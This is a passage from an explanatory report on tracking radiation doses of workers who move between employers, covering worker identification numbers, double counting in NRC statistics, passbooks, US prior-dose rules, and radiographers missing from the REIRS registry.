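| United Kingdom | National Insurance and National Health numbers, name, sex, birth date | a wrong or missing number |
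| United States | identification number and its type | different types given at different sites |
| South Korea (the two studies) | personal details such as name and birth date | spelling, wrong dates, people with the same details |

If a registry uses a general identification number, nobody has to issue a new one, and most workers can find theirs in their own papers. This works less well for people who have come from abroad.

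### Foreign workers, new surnames and typing errors

For workers without a German social security number, Germany's BfS can calculate an SSR number from a foreign number that belongs unmistakably to the worker, will not change during their working life, and remains available to them or their employer. In most countries the national identification number or social security number qualifies. If a worker has no suitable number, the office may in certain cases assign an SSR number from personal data alone, which brings back some of the weaknesses of identifying people by that data.

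Another risk arises when a worker's circumstances change. Suppose a Polish welder gets an SSR number through a Polish identity number, then later joins a German firm and gets a German social security number. If the new employer applies again using the German number, the calculation starts from a different number and could produce a second SSR number. The certificate should prevent this. MPA NRW's *Pflichtdaten nach StrlSchG* (2025), a guide from a German dosimetry service, advises employers that a worker who already has an SSR number should also have a certificate, and that they should apply for a new number only if the worker doesn't have one. This works only if the welder has kept the certificate and the employer asks for it.

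Surnames matter less once a registry has a reliable number for each worker, but they remain useful for checking it. Germany therefore collects the name at birth, which marriage does not change. According to the *Kurzanleitung Online Portal*, a short guide to its website, MPA NRW requires this field even when the birth name and current surname are the same. It also asks employers to check the birth name of unmarried workers, since theirs can differ too. Canada's record has a field for any previous surname, which would have connected Marie Roy to Marie Gagnon.

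A mistyped birth date does little harm if the identification number is right, because the registry can still find the file by number and the mismatched date reveals the mistake. A mistyped number is more serious because it may match nobody, which splits the worker's record, or match someone else. Comparing names and birth dates should catch most matches to the wrong person, so it makes sense to keep these details even where the registry matches records by number.

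Germany encrypts social security numbers to produce SSR numbers, which makes a mistyped digit harder to trace. With ordinary numbers, a clerk can search for entries that differ by one digit. But a good cryptographic process turns nearly identical inputs into completely different outputs, and the BfS no longer has the social security numbers to compare. If a wrong digit got past any checks in the portal, the remaining clue would be two SSR numbers with the same name, birth date and birthplace.

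### What double counting does to the averages

Split records also distort statistics, even when nobody is close to a limit. The NRC publishes US figures before and after combining each person's records, so the effect can be measured. Each licensee that has to report (many do not) sends one record a year for each person it monitored. A contractor who visited five plants appears as five people until the NRC combines the records.

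Combining each person's records leaves the total dose unchanged but lowers the count of people, so the average goes up. Suppose a contractor receives 0.1 rem at each of three plants, and a permanent employee receives 0.1 rem at one. The four records add up to 0.4 rem, an average of 0.1 rem per record. But only two people received that dose, so the average per person is 0.2 rem.

Lewis, Hagemeyer and McCormick (2013), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2011*, made this correction for 2011. Licensees had sent in 204,561 records, which belonged to 149,927 people. The surplus of 54,634 came from 31,910 transient workers, who had an average of 2.7 records each. To get the "average measurable dose", the NRC leaves out everyone whose result was zero or too small to detect. It then divides the collective dose, which is the sum of all individual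 doses in person-rem, by the number who remain:

$$\frac{11{,}097}{88{,}606} = 0.13 \text{ rem per record} \qquad \frac{11{,}097}{66{,}408} = 0.17 \text{ rem per person}$$

In the units used elsewhere, the average rose from 1.3 to 1.7 mSv. The latest edition, published in March 2026, covers 2024 and gives separate figures for commercial power reactors.

| | 2011, all reporting licensees | 2024, all reporting licensees | 2024, power reactors only |
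|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring records | 204,561 | 133,240 | 122,389 |
| People | 149,927 | 90,579 | 81,608 |
| Records with a measurable dose | 88,606 | 59,338 | 52,082 |
| People with a measurable dose | 66,408 | 42,352 | 35,720 |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 11,097 | 6,816 | 4,903 |
| Average per record (rem) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Average per person (rem) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

(The 2011 figures are easy to mix up. The NRC's *Reporting of Occupational Exposure*, a staff paper, gives 191,538 records for reactors alone and then treats the 149,927 people as reactor workers. Lewis and colleagues give that number for all reporting licensees, so it belongs with the 204,561 records.)

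The correction also changes the trend. Before rounding, the average dose per record fell by about 8 percent between 2011 and 2024, but the average per person fell by only about 4 percent. Roughly half of the apparent improvement came from spreading the same people's doses over more records.

Among transient workers, the average measurable dose in 2024 was 0.10 rem per record and 0.21 rem per person. The second figure is about double the first, although the NRC describes the difference as a 45 percent increase, which fits the rise from 0.11 to 0.16 rem for all workers. Transients made up a quarter of the people monitored and received about half of the collective dose.

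In 2024, transient workers had seven records of 2 rem (20 mSv) or more. After the NRC combined each worker's records, 18 transient workers had totals that high. The seven records belong to at most seven people, so at least 11 workers reached 20 mSv without receiving that much at any one site. Nobody in the database exceeded the American limit, but these workers would have reached or exceeded the EU's usual limit of 20 mSv a year.

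Even the corrected figures depend on each worker having a single identification number. If a transient worker has records under two numbers, the NRC still counts two people and the average dose comes out slightly too low. Readers also have to check whether a published figure has been corrected at all. ORISE's *Definitions*, which explains the terms in the US Department of Energy's dose statistics, notes that the department's "number of individuals" is the number of dose records, so it can count the same person more than once. Comparing the department's average with the NRC's corrected one would make the doses of the department's workers look lower than they are.

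### The privacy objection

A lifelong number is useful because it connects records from different times and places, and people object to it for the same reason. A dose file shows where someone worked, when, and how much radiation they received. An employer or insurer might treat it as a forecast of cancer. If the same number also identifies the worker in tax, pension or medical records, anyone with access to two of these databases can combine information that the worker gave for separate purposes.

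Germany created the SSR number for radiation protection alone. Frasch says the BfS worked out the design with the federal data protection commissioner and the federal information security office, among others. The system that calculates the numbers is separate from the dose register, and nobody can work backwards from an SSR number to a social security number. But the same input always gives the same output, so anyone able to run the calculation could try possible social security numbers until one matched. The SSR number mainly keeps the dose file from becoming an easy way into other official files. It does not make workers anonymous, because the office also processes their names and birth dates alongside it.

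The British registry exists to link radiation doses with cancer and death records, so it cannot separate its data in this way and relies instead on rules about access and use. The UK Health Security Agency restricts the database to authorised users, does not release identifiable information for any other purpose, and publishes only statistical results. Ethics committees approved the study in 1981 and again in 2016. The agency can legally process workers' data without asking for their consent, but anyone can opt out at any time, and about 1 percent do.

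Letting workers opt out is reasonable for a health study, which loses little if one in a hundred leaves. It would be a serious weakness in a registry that checks dose limits, because the workers closest to the limit would have the most to gain from leaving.

Workers can also ask to see what a registry holds about them, which gives them a chance to find mistakes. The FIM-Portal, a German catalogue of public services, lists this right for the SSR register, and Canada's web portal serves the same purpose. Thomas Müller would probably notice a plant where he had never worked. Marie Roy might have more trouble noticing a mistake, because a search under her new name could return a file whose entries were all correct but which left out the plant where she worked as Gagnon.

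## Checking a visiting worker's past dose before entry

A complete, correctly matched registry file on a worker can prevent an excess dose only if someone at the site looks up the worker's total before the next job starts and turns the worker away if the job could take that total past the limit. This requires information from both the contractor who employs the worker and the organisation that runs the site.

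### From the job offer to the exit estimate

The check begins before anybody travels. Under the IAEA's GSG-7, the site's managers tell the contractor what radiation hazards the job involves, the highest dose they expect the contractor's workers to receive, and what training and dosimeters the workers need. The contractor uses this information to choose whom to send.

The contractor then gives the site each worker's qualifications, dose history and fitness for work. At a nuclear plant, this can start with an access approval form. The plant adds the areas the worker may enter and the permit's start and end dates. Processing can take several days. When the worker arrives, the plant should check the details again, along with the worker's dose over the current calendar year, the past twelve months and the past five years. A worker who received 15 mSv in November and December starts January with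 a calendar-year total of zero, but the twelve-month figure still includes that dose.

The comparison itself is a subtraction. The site can admit the worker if

$$L - D_{\text{read}} - D_{\text{est}} \ge J$$

where L is the annual limit, D_read is this year's dose from badges that a laboratory has read, D_est is the estimated dose since the last of those readings, and J is the highest dose the site expects from the job. If the allowance is too small, the site can refuse the worker or offer a shorter task.

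A nuclear plant may also set an individual dose objective for the visit. For short contracts, the IAEA recommends scaling the objective to their length. Under a limit of 20 mSv a year, a three-month contract would get 5 mSv, so a worker who kept to the objective on four such contracts in a row would stay within the limit even if the sites never exchanged records. But a three-week outage would get only about 1.2 mSv, which would rule out all the 6 mSv jobs in the earlier example.

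When the work is finished, the site compares the doses received with those it predicted. The badge result may be weeks away, so the IAEA suggests recording an estimate in the meantime, based on evidence such as workplace radiation measurements. The next site can then subtract this estimate from the worker's dose limit to work out how much more the worker may receive.

### A fitter with an unread badge

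Suppose a fitter works under a 20 mSv annual limit and wears the employer's badge at every site, with a new badge each quarter. On 1 September the fitter arrives at a plant for a job that could give a dose of up to 8 mSv. The laboratory has read the badges for January to June, which total 9.4 mSv. The fitter is still wearing the current badge, so nobody has read it. The fitter also wore it during a job at another plant in July and August, and that plant estimated the dose at 3.1 mSv when the fitter left.

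| | Counting the estimate (mSv) | Ignoring it (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Badges already read, January to June | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Unread badge, July and August | 3.1 | not counted |
| Remaining allowance | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Highest dose expected from the job | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Decision | refuse, or shorten the job | admit |

The plant counts the estimated dose from the unread badge, so it offers the fitter only a part of the job that should give no more than 5 mSv. If it ignored the badge, it would admit the fitter for the whole job, and the year's total could reach 20.5 mSv. The fitter leaves on 26 September with an estimated 4.6 mSv from the visit and a running total of 17.1 mSv.

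In October the laboratory reads the badge for July to September and finds 7.2 mSv for both jobs together, compared with the 7.7 mSv estimated. The fitter's total for the year therefore drops to 16.6 mSv, and the remaining allowance rises by 0.5 mSv. The reading has to replace both estimates. If a clerk adds it to them instead, the total becomes 24.3 mSv and the fitter appears to have broken the limit.

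An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the next site may admit someone it should have refused. In its guidance *Work with ionising radiation* (2018), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, prefers a quick estimate that tends to overstate the dose to a more accurate one that takes days or weeks. It also warns that gross overestimates can restrict workers unnecessarily.

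### The radiation passbook

In the example, the plant needed the total from the badges already read and the other plant's estimate, which came from different places. A radiation passbook puts both figures in one place.

European law has had special rules for these workers since the Outside Workers Directive of 1990 (90/641/Euratom). The UK made regulations in 1993 to implement it, according to HSE's guide for inspectors, *The ionising radiations regulations 1999, outside workers*. Directive 2013/59/Euratom later merged the 1990 directive with four others. When Great Britain implemented the new directive, it widened the term "outside worker" to include people who expect only low doses.

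Only "classified" outside workers need a British passbook. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Classified Persons including Classified Outside Workers* (2020), employers must classify anyone likely to receive more than 6 mSv in a year, or high doses to the eyes, skin, hands or feet. For unclassified visitors, a site must have written arrangements that keep their cumulative dose for the year below the level for classification. This is hard to guarantee for someone who moves between sites, because without a passbook the second site can't see the dose from the first.

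British law lists what a passbook must contain. The entries come from three organisations.

| Entry | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Serial number, date of issue, issuer's details and endorsement | dosimetry service |
| Worker's name, birth date, gender and National Insurance number | dosimetry service or employer |
| Employer's contact details | employer |
| Last medical review and whether the worker is fit for the work | employer |
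| Dose limits that apply to the worker | employer |
| Dose for the year to date, and the end date of the last badge period | employer, from the dosimetry service's figures |
| Name and address of each site, dates of work there, estimated dose | site |

A site adds estimates only for work done after the last badge period ended, because the recorded total already includes the dose from earlier work. The fitter's passbook would show 9.4 mSv up to 30 June, so the plant would add estimates only for work after that date.

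Dosimetry services buy blank passbooks from HSE and allocate them to named workers, directly or through employers. A worker who changes jobs can keep using the same passbook until it is full, once the new employer has entered its details. HSE points out that closing a passbook at the end of a calendar year avoids copying a part-year total into the next passbook.

Only people authorised by the dosimetry service or the relevant employer may write in the passbook, and anyone who enters dose estimates needs training. The site normally makes one entry for the whole job, before the worker leaves. If the site can't estimate the dose because it is investigating an exposure, it records that in the passbook so the next site doesn't mistake a missing figure for a zero.

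### Forgery and loss

Workers carry their passbooks between sites, and those close to the dose limit have a reason to alter the record. British regulations forbid classified outside workers to misuse their passbook or falsify anything in it, and nobody may transfer a passbook to another worker. A site can check the passbook's serial number and the issuer's endorsement.

A photograph would make it harder to borrow somebody else's passbook. The British list doesn't require one. The Czech passbook has a space for one, according to examples in the Nuclear Institute's *Personal Dosimetry Management*, an older guide for the British nuclear industry.

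The badge provides a later check. If the fitter had erased the 3.1 mSv entry, the September plant might not have known about that dose, but the badge would still have recorded it, and the dosimetry service would have added it to the fitter's official record in October. Forgery therefore works best against the site that most needs the information, and only until the badge reading is added to the official record.

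The Ministry of Defence has a procedure for its own staff who lose their passbooks. The worker reports the loss at once, and the employer investigates and assesses or estimates the worker's dose. The new passbook must carry the word "replacement". If the old one turns up, the worker has to return it so that nobody carries two passbooks with different totals. The employer and the dosimetry service both keep a record of passbooks issued and lost.

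### Passbooks in other countries

A site that takes workers from abroad has to recognise many formats of dose record. The examples in the Nuclear Institute's guide include booklets from France, Germany and Spain, and pairs of A4 sheets from Finland, Sweden and Portugal. The French booklet has no medical data, so a British site would have to get proof of fitness some other way. The guide also mentions Swedish workers who had been incorrectly using British passbooks.

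Estonia links its passbook to its national dose register. Under the Environmental Board's *Guide for filling the Outside Worker's Radiation Passbook*, the employer enters the worker's current-year doses only if the register doesn't already have them. Doses from the new job go in a separate part, with one table for each site. After the work, the passbook goes back to the Environmental Board, a government agency, which needs it to enter the doses in the register.

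Leaving earlier doses out of the passbook when the state register already holds them avoids copying errors. But a blank space for earlier doses can then mean either that the worker received none this year or that they are all in the register. A site that checked only the passbook could admit a worker without knowing that they had already received 18 mSv this year. The register also depends on somebody returning the passbook. The site can forward it if the employer agrees. Otherwise the site gives it to the employer or the worker, and the new doses may not reach the register.

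Japan was already using a passport that combined security and dose data when the NRC was revising its radiation rules. In the Federal Register (1991), the US government's official journal, the NRC called the passport a success. Some people had asked for a similar "traveling dose history" in the United States. The NRC declined because it has authority over its licensees but not over individual workers, so it could not require workers to carry and hand over a record.

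### The American method

The United States therefore requires each licensee to find out a worker's earlier dose. The rule, *Determination of prior occupational dose*, is section 20.2104 of Title 10 in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The version cited here is from July 2026, when the NRC was proposing changes to its radiation rules.

If a worker is likely to receive enough dose in a year for the rules to require monitoring, the licensee must determine how much the worker has already received that year. The licensee doesn't need doses from earlier years for ordinary work, because the American limit has no five-year average. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* notes that some licensees use them anyway to control a worker's lifetime or average dose.

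The rules allow a dose on top of the annual limit for an exceptional job, called a "planned special exposure". Before one, the licensee must also check earlier years, and find out about all the worker's previous planned special exposures and every lifetime dose above the limits, including any from accidents.

A licensee may accept a signed statement of the worker's dose for the current year, either from the worker or from the worker's most recent employer in radiation work. It can also get the figure by telephone, letter or electronic message, but must ask for written verification if it can't establish that the report is genuine. For the cumulative record, it may accept an up-to-date NRC Form 4 signed by the worker and countersigned by an employer.

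Form 4, the Cumulative Occupational Dose History, is the closest American equivalent of a passbook. It lists each period of the worker's exposure. The licensee fills in the form from the reports it has obtained, marks any period without data, and keeps the form. The next licensee has to prepare or update its own form.

Accepting a worker's own statement of past dose makes hiring quick, and a worker who has just left a job may know the figure better than anyone. But, as with Canada's web portal, the figure comes from the person with the most to lose if it is high. The last employer has less reason to lie but may not know about jobs the worker did for other firms.

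### When records are missing

If a licensee can't get a complete record, it must reduce the worker's allowance for the current year by 1.25 rem (12.5 mSv) for each quarter without records in which the worker could have been exposed. In rem, the remaining allowance is

$$A = 5 - D - 1.25\,m$$

where D is the documented dose for the year and m is the number of missing quarters. The NRC's own example is an experienced worker who joins a company on 1 July without any records. Two missing quarters cost 2.5 rem, so the company should hold the worker to 2.5 rem (25 mSv) until the records arrive. The worker is also unavailable for planned special exposures. Someone who joins late in the fourth quarter with nothing on file for the whole year has no occupational allowance left, and can receive no more than the limit for a member of the public, 0.1 rem.

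The deduction is a quarter of the annual limit, but a worker can receive most of the year's permitted dose in a single quarter. Suppose a worker received 3 rem in the first quarter and the records are missing. The next licensee deducts 1.25 rem from the 5 rem annual limit and may allow 3.75 rem more, so the total could reach 6.75 rem. With the correct record, the licensee would have allowed only 2 rem more. A worker with a high dose in one quarter could therefore be allowed more radiation if the records were lost.

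An earlier, stricter version of the rule required licensees to assume that the worker had received the full limit for the missing period, and to record that dose. Several commenters on the proposed revision objected that these fictitious doses would distort health studies, because workers would appear to have received more radiation than they did, making each unit of radiation look less harmful. The NRC agreed, so the deduction now restricts the worker's exposure for the rest of the year, but the permanent record shows the missing period as a gap.

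Britain uses the same proportion but enters it in the worker's dose record. If a classified worker's badge is lost and the employer can't estimate the dose, the dosimetry service records a "notional dose" equal to the share of the annual limit for the period the badge covered. For three months under a 20 mSv limit, that is 5 mSv. HSE calls this a last resort, and the entry must be labelled so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

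### Passbook, registry or letter

A site can learn about past dose from a passbook, an online registry query, or a letter or call from an employer.

| | Passbook | Online registry query | Employer's letter or call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | last site's estimate is usually there on arrival | immediate answer, but the newest doses may be missing | minutes to weeks, depending on who replies |
| Tampering | the worker carries it and could alter it | the worker can't alter the central file, but could show an old copy | a letter is easy to fake, though the site can call back |
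| Coverage | workers who must have one, and sites that fill it in | doses that somebody has filed with that registry | usually only what that employer knows |
| Cost | booklets, plus trained staff at every site | expensive to build, cheap to consult | little to set up, but staff time for every request |

The registry is the best source for badges that a laboratory has read, and the passbook for the weeks since then. A site that uses both would have nearly all the information the fitter's plant needed in September. A letter works well for a worker with one long-term employer, but poorly for one who has had five since January.

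Passbooks also take time, and British regulators have allowed exceptions. Under the 1999 rules, HSE told its inspectors that a site could let a visitor start work without handing over a passbook if the employer had given the necessary assurances by telephone or fax. HSE could also exempt workers, such as painters, who were classified only because of their work at one site. They had to declare that they didn't work in controlled radiation areas elsewhere, and the exemption ended if they did. That seems reasonable, since a passbook adds little for someone who does radiation work at only one site. In its 2018 guidance, HSE tells the site to check that a classified visitor's passbook is up to date before entry.

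### What electronic dosimeters change

When the fitter left on 26 September, the plant could read 4.6 mSv from an electronic dosimeter and write it in the passbook the same day. HSE's older guidance for inspectors described direct-reading dosimeters as often the most practicable way to quickly estimate whole-body dose from external radiation.

They also help show where a dose came from. Doctors who work at several hospitals often wear their main employer's badge everywhere. The IAEA warns that if this badge shows a high dose, nobody may be able to tell which hospital should investigate. Its solution is for doctors to wear a separate badge at each hospital, and possibly the main employer's badge at all of them for the official record. For people with several employers, HSE also allows an approved electronic dosimeter that records the dose from each job.

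Like ordinary badges, electronic dosimeters don't measure the dose from inhaled radioactive material, and one worn on the chest may miss a high dose to the hands or eyes. Estimating these doses takes longer, so the site may have to send the results to the employer after the worker has left.

The next site also can't use the reading on an electronic dosimeter until somebody passes it on, and most of the remaining delay comes from this paperwork. If the fitter finishes at two in the morning, the person who fills in passbooks may not be at work. HSE requires sites to make special arrangements for work outside normal hours, and to tell the employer the dose estimate as soon as possible if nobody could enter it in the passbook.

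### When each side thinks the other is counting

Suppose the contractor assumes that the plant checks visitors' totals, while the plant assumes that the contractor wouldn't send anybody close to the limit. If the fitter then goes over 20 mSv, both organisations have failed in their duties. Under the international requirements that the IAEA quotes in GSG-7, the site's licensee must obtain the worker's dose history from the employer and give the relevant records to both employer and worker. The employer remains responsible for the worker's record, even if the contract says the site will make the entries.

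The wording of the British regulations leaves some room for this misunderstanding. Before a classified visitor enters, the site must take all reasonable steps to ensure the visitor has individual dose monitoring, protective equipment, training and a certificate of fitness. The list doesn't expressly include subtracting the job's expected dose from what remains of the worker's dose limit. The Ministry of Defence fills this gap at its own sites by telling the local radiation supervisor to look up the visitor's dose for the year and check that the work won't take them past any limit.

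In a British court, either employer can defend itself by showing that it had a written contract under which the other would perform the duty, and that the breach happened because the other failed to do so. Merely assuming that the other would do it is not a defence. Unless the court permits otherwise, the employer must also give the prosecutor notice and a copy of the contract at least seven clear days before the hearing. Both employers therefore have good reason to agree in writing, before the job starts, which of them will add up the worker's doses.

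A careful division of duties can still fail when somebody works in two places at once. Suppose a doctor has 8 mSv of her annual dose allowance left in October and works at two hospitals, each of which expects to give her 5 mSv by the end of the year. Both hospitals check her record, correctly find 8 mSv, and admit her. She could finish the year 2 mSv over the limit because neither hospital set aside any of the allowance for the other.

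HSE expects employers in this position to share their dose figures, so that each knows the combined total. In 1991 the NRC suggested that the simplest solution was for two employers to split the dose limit, in half or in some other proportion, and for each to stay below its share. This works without any further exchange of records, but the employers have to know about each other first. Also, if one employer uses only 0.5 rem of its share, the other can't use the rest without a new agreement.

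## Industrial radiographers missing from the United States registry

Two employers can split a worker's dose limit between them only if they know about each other. In principle, they could find out from REIRS, the NRC's dose database, but it holds few records for industrial radiographers because most work for firms that don't have to report to it. Radiographers often move between sites, and they have the highest average dose of any group that reports to REIRS.

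### How the registry began

The registry dates from 1968, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, regulated the American nuclear industry. In December of that year the AEC published a rule requiring four kinds of licensee to send dose reports to its headquarters: nuclear power reactors, industrial radiographers, firms that process or fabricate nuclear fuel, and firms that manufacture or distribute radioactive materials. It chose them because it thought their workers were the most likely to receive significant doses. In its 2014 issue paper on dose reporting, the NRC lists five purposes of the rule. The first was to identify people monitored by more than one licensee or AEC contractor. (The issue paper dates the rule to 19 December 1968, while the NRC's annual report for 2024 gives 4 November.)

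The early reports were poorly suited to tracking a worker's dose across employers. Each licensee sent a yearly summary of how many people had received doses in each range, and reported an individual's dose only when that person stopped working there. If a radiographer changed firms in June, the AEC would get an individual report from the old firm, but the dose at the new firm would be included only in yearly summaries until the radiographer left that firm too. The NRC revised the rule in 1991, and since 1994 licensees in the reporting categories have had to file an annual record for each worker they must monitor.

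The annual records are due by 30 April of the following year, so a dose from January 2024 could have taken almost 16 months to reach REIRS. The registry can show that somebody exceeded the limit last year, but a firm that hires a radiographer in September cannot use it to find out what dose the radiographer has received since January.

### What radiographers do

Industrial radiographers look for hidden flaws in metal. They place a small sealed source, usually iridium-192 or cobalt-60, on one side of a weld, and its gamma rays pass through the metal to a film or detector on the other side. More radiation gets through where the metal has a crack or hollow, so the flaw shows up in the image. The source travels in a shielded device called a camera. Some firms work in a permanent, shielded facility, but many send crews to temporary job sites to inspect pipelines, boilers and steel structures.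 The NRC attributes radiographers' high doses to the type and location of this field work. On an oil platform or a raised tank, a crew may have little shielding and no room to move further from the source. Crews take the camera from site to site, and a radiographer who changes firms may have dose records with several employers.

### Most radiographers work under state licences

The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to transfer much of its authority over radioactive materials to individual states. The state's governor and the NRC's chairman sign an agreement, and the state then issues licences and enforces its own regulations. These "Agreement States" regulate most hospitals, laboratories and radiography firms within their borders. The NRC still licenses all commercial power reactors, fuel plants and spent-fuel storage sites, including those in Agreement States.

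A state's programme has to be compatible with the NRC's, but it doesn't have to copy every rule. States must adopt basic radiation protection standards in essentially identical form, but they don't have to adopt rules the NRC places in Category D, which include the duty to report to REIRS. An Agreement State therefore enforces the same 5 rem annual limit as the NRC, but its licensees don't have to send their workers' doses to the registry.

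In its 2014 paper, the NRC counted 37 Agreement States, which oversaw about 19,600 of the country's 22,400 materials licences, or 87.5 percent. In the annual report published in March 2026, the NRC said the states regulated more than eight times as many facilities as it did, a share of at least 89 percent. The newer figure is more relevant to radiographers, but the two aren't quite comparable, because it covers only radiography, the manufacture and distribution of radioactive materials, and low-level waste disposal.

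This arrangement can leave a misleading file. Suppose a radiographer spends two weeks checking welds at a nuclear plant and the rest of the year on pipelines for a firm in Texas, an Agreement State. If the plant monitors the radiographer, it will report the dose from those two weeks, and REIRS will show a small dose for the year with no record of the pipeline work.

A worker can also come under several regulators in a single week. The NRC gives the example of a doctor who practises in Washington, DC; Alexandria, Virginia; and Bethesda, Maryland. The NRC regulates the work in Washington, and Virginia and Maryland, both Agreement States, regulate the rest. In 2014 neither the NRC nor the states could independently determine whether such a doctor's combined dose was over the limit.

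### The doses that do reach the registry

For 2011, REIRS received reports from 62 radiography licensees, covering 2,533 people. Of these, 87 percent had a measurable dose, averaging 0.73 rem (7.3 mSv). That is more than four times the average for reactor workers, which was 0.17 rem after the correction for transient workers.

The NRC's staff compared the 2011 reports with a 2013 list of active licences and found that only 71 percent of radiography licensees with temporary job sites had complied with the reporting requirement. The figure was 25 percent for nuclear pharmacies, which prepare radioactive medicines, and 3 percent for one class of manufacturers and distributors. Some licensees had misunderstood the rule, explaining that none of their workers had exceeded 10 percent of the annual limit. That threshold applies to the dose a worker is likely to receive and helps determine whether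 the licensee must monitor that worker. Once monitoring is compulsory, a licensee in one of the reporting categories must report the result, however small.

The table shows the records for 2024, before the NRC combined those of workers with more than one employer.

| Kind of licensee | Licensees reporting | Records with a measurable dose | Average measurable dose (rem) | Records of 2 rem or more | Covers the whole country? |
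|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 93 | 52,082 | 0.09 | 7 | yes |
| Industrial radiography | 51 | 2,746 | 0.50 | 102 | no |
| Manufacturing and distribution | 13 | 1,221 | 0.19 | 10 | no |
| Fuel plants | 7 | 3,267 | 0.09 | 0 | yes |
| Separately licensed spent-fuel storage | 2 | 22 | 0.07 | 0 | yes |

(The 93 in the top row are reactors, some of which share a site.)

Radiographers had about 2 percent of all monitoring records but received 20 percent of the collective dose. They accounted for 102 of the 119 records of 2 rem or more, and for all 25 records of 3 rem or more. The highest dose was 4.453 rem, 89 percent of the American limit. Two rem is 20 mSv, the EU's usual annual limit, so all 102 would have reached or exceeded it.

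The radiographers' average dose depends heavily on which firms report. At High Mountain Inspection Services, 66 people with measurable doses averaged 1.22 rem, while 65 people at the shipbuilder Electric Boat averaged 0.014 rem. The fall in the average from 0.73 rem in 2011 to 0.50 rem in 2024 may therefore reflect safer work, a different mix of firms, or both. Similarly, when the collective dose of the NRC's own radiography licensees rose in 2011, the NRC could not tell whether the same had happened nationally.

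### What Agreement State firms volunteered

In 2010 the NRC was considering whether to lower the annual dose limit from 5 rem to 2 rem, and wanted to know how many workers this would affect. In August it made a special request to the Agreement States for the doses of radiographers and nuclear pharmacy workers from 2000 to 2009. REIRS had received only 3,131 records from Agreement State licensees for 1997 to 2009, and it received another 37,491 after the request.

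*Occupational Radiation Exposure at Agreement State-Licensed Materials Facilities, 1997-2010* (Lewis, Hagemeyer and McCormick, 2012) analysed the combined data, which came from 312 licensees, about 2 percent of all those in Agreement States. Most were nuclear pharmacies or radiography firms. Radiographers made up 19 percent of the people with a measurable dose but received 52 percent of the collective dose, or an average of roughly 0.5 rem each. About 4 percent of them received 2 rem or more, compared with 0.2 percent of the pharmacy workers.

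These results are close to the 2024 figures for the NRC's own radiography licensees, where the average dose was 0.50 rem and 3.7 percent of workers received 2 rem or more. If Agreement State radiography firms are eight times as numerous and otherwise similar, they would have added about 800 records of 2 rem or more in 2024. This is a rough guess, partly because firms chose whether to answer the NRC's letter, and those with high doses or untidy files had less reason to do so. Lewis and colleagues call the data a representative sample but warn that a general assessment may not apply to the full range of Agreement State work.

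The data give little idea of how often radiographers change employers. Lewis and colleagues found that just over 1 percent of the people in the records may have been counted more than once because they worked at several facilities in a year, and judged the effect on doses to be minimal. But a move appears in the data only if both firms report. Suppose each firm reports with probability p, independently of the others, and a worker has two employers in a year. Among workers like this who appear in the registry at all, the share who appear twice is

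$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

If 2 percent of firms report, and every radiographer works for two firms a year, only about 1 percent of the radiographers in the registry would be recorded under both firms. Radiography firms probably responded at a higher rate than other licensees, since the letter was aimed at them, but even if 10 percent reported, the share would be only about 5 percent.

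Lewis and colleagues describe three cases between 1997 and 2010 in which an Agreement State worker exceeded the 5 rem limit. In two of them, one employer's records alone showed more than 5 rem. One of the workers was a nuclear pharmacy technician who received 5.44 rem while trying to fix a machine without checking his pocket dosimeter.

In the third case, a radiographer's doses from two employers together exceeded the annual limit. In November 2005, the radiation safety officer of a radiography firm was updating the staff's dose records and couldn't find the report from the radiographer's previous employer. The report eventually turned up and showed 3.918 rem. The radiographer had received another 1.795 rem at the new firm, which brought the year's total to 5.713 rem (57 mSv). The firm reported the breach to the Texas health department.

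The NRC's standard deduction for missing records might not have prevented this, because with two quarters of records missing, the new firm could still have permitted 2.5 rem, more than the radiographer received there. REIRS wouldn't have helped either, because even if both firms had reported to it, their annual records would not have been due until the following April.

### Attempts to widen reporting

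The NRC took over from the AEC in January 1975, and in May it proposed extending the reporting rule to every holder of an NRC specific licence, including hospitals, universities and firms that use radioactive sources in oil wells. It received 36 comments. Most supported the idea and suggested improvements, while most of the opposition came from medical licensees.

Their main practical objection was that the extra paperwork would raise the cost of health care. The NRC tested this in August 1976 by asking all its specific licensees to volunteer their 1975 data and report the cost of preparing it. The median was 2.75 minutes and $0.65 per monitored person. At that rate, a hospital with 200 badge wearers would have spent about nine hours and $130 a year. Licensees who found the job difficult may not have replied, and the median doesn't reflect how expensive the worst cases were. But the true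 cost would have had to be many times higher to noticeably affect a hospital's budget.

The medical licensees also argued the data would have no practical value, because doses in medicine were already as low as reasonably achievable and the existing rules on reporting overexposures were adequate. Some thought only licensees with repeated overexposures should have to file annual reports. This might work for staff with one employer, but not for someone who received 3 rem at each of two hospitals.

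Another objection was that a hospital couldn't tell how much of a worker's dose came from NRC-licensed material and how much came from sources the NRC doesn't regulate, such as X-ray machines. That makes it hard to use the data to judge how well the NRC's rules work. It matters much less for checking a person's dose against the limit, since the limit covers both kinds of source.

In September 1978 the NRC adopted the wider rule, but only for data from 1978 and 1979, after which it would decide whether to continue. Amendments in the early 1980s removed the wider requirement and added three kinds of waste and spent-fuel facility to the original four reporting categories. Only five of the seven categories now report, because the NRC currently has no licensees in the other two.

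A permanent version of the rule would have brought hospitals into the registry but few additional radiographers. The rule applied only to the NRC's own licensees, whose radiographers already had to report.

The commissioners returned to the subject in December 2012, when they instructed their staff to improve reporting by both NRC and Agreement State licensees. The staff's 2014 paper set out five options:

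- make no change, which would not have followed the commissioners' instruction
- get better compliance from licensees that already had to report
- add more kinds of licensee
- add them gradually, with different starting dates
- require Agreement States to adopt the reporting rule

Only the last option would have made Agreement State radiographers report. It would also have required the most cooperation, because dozens of states would have had to change their rules. Before settling on a proposal, the staff asked the public and the industry to comment on each type of licence.

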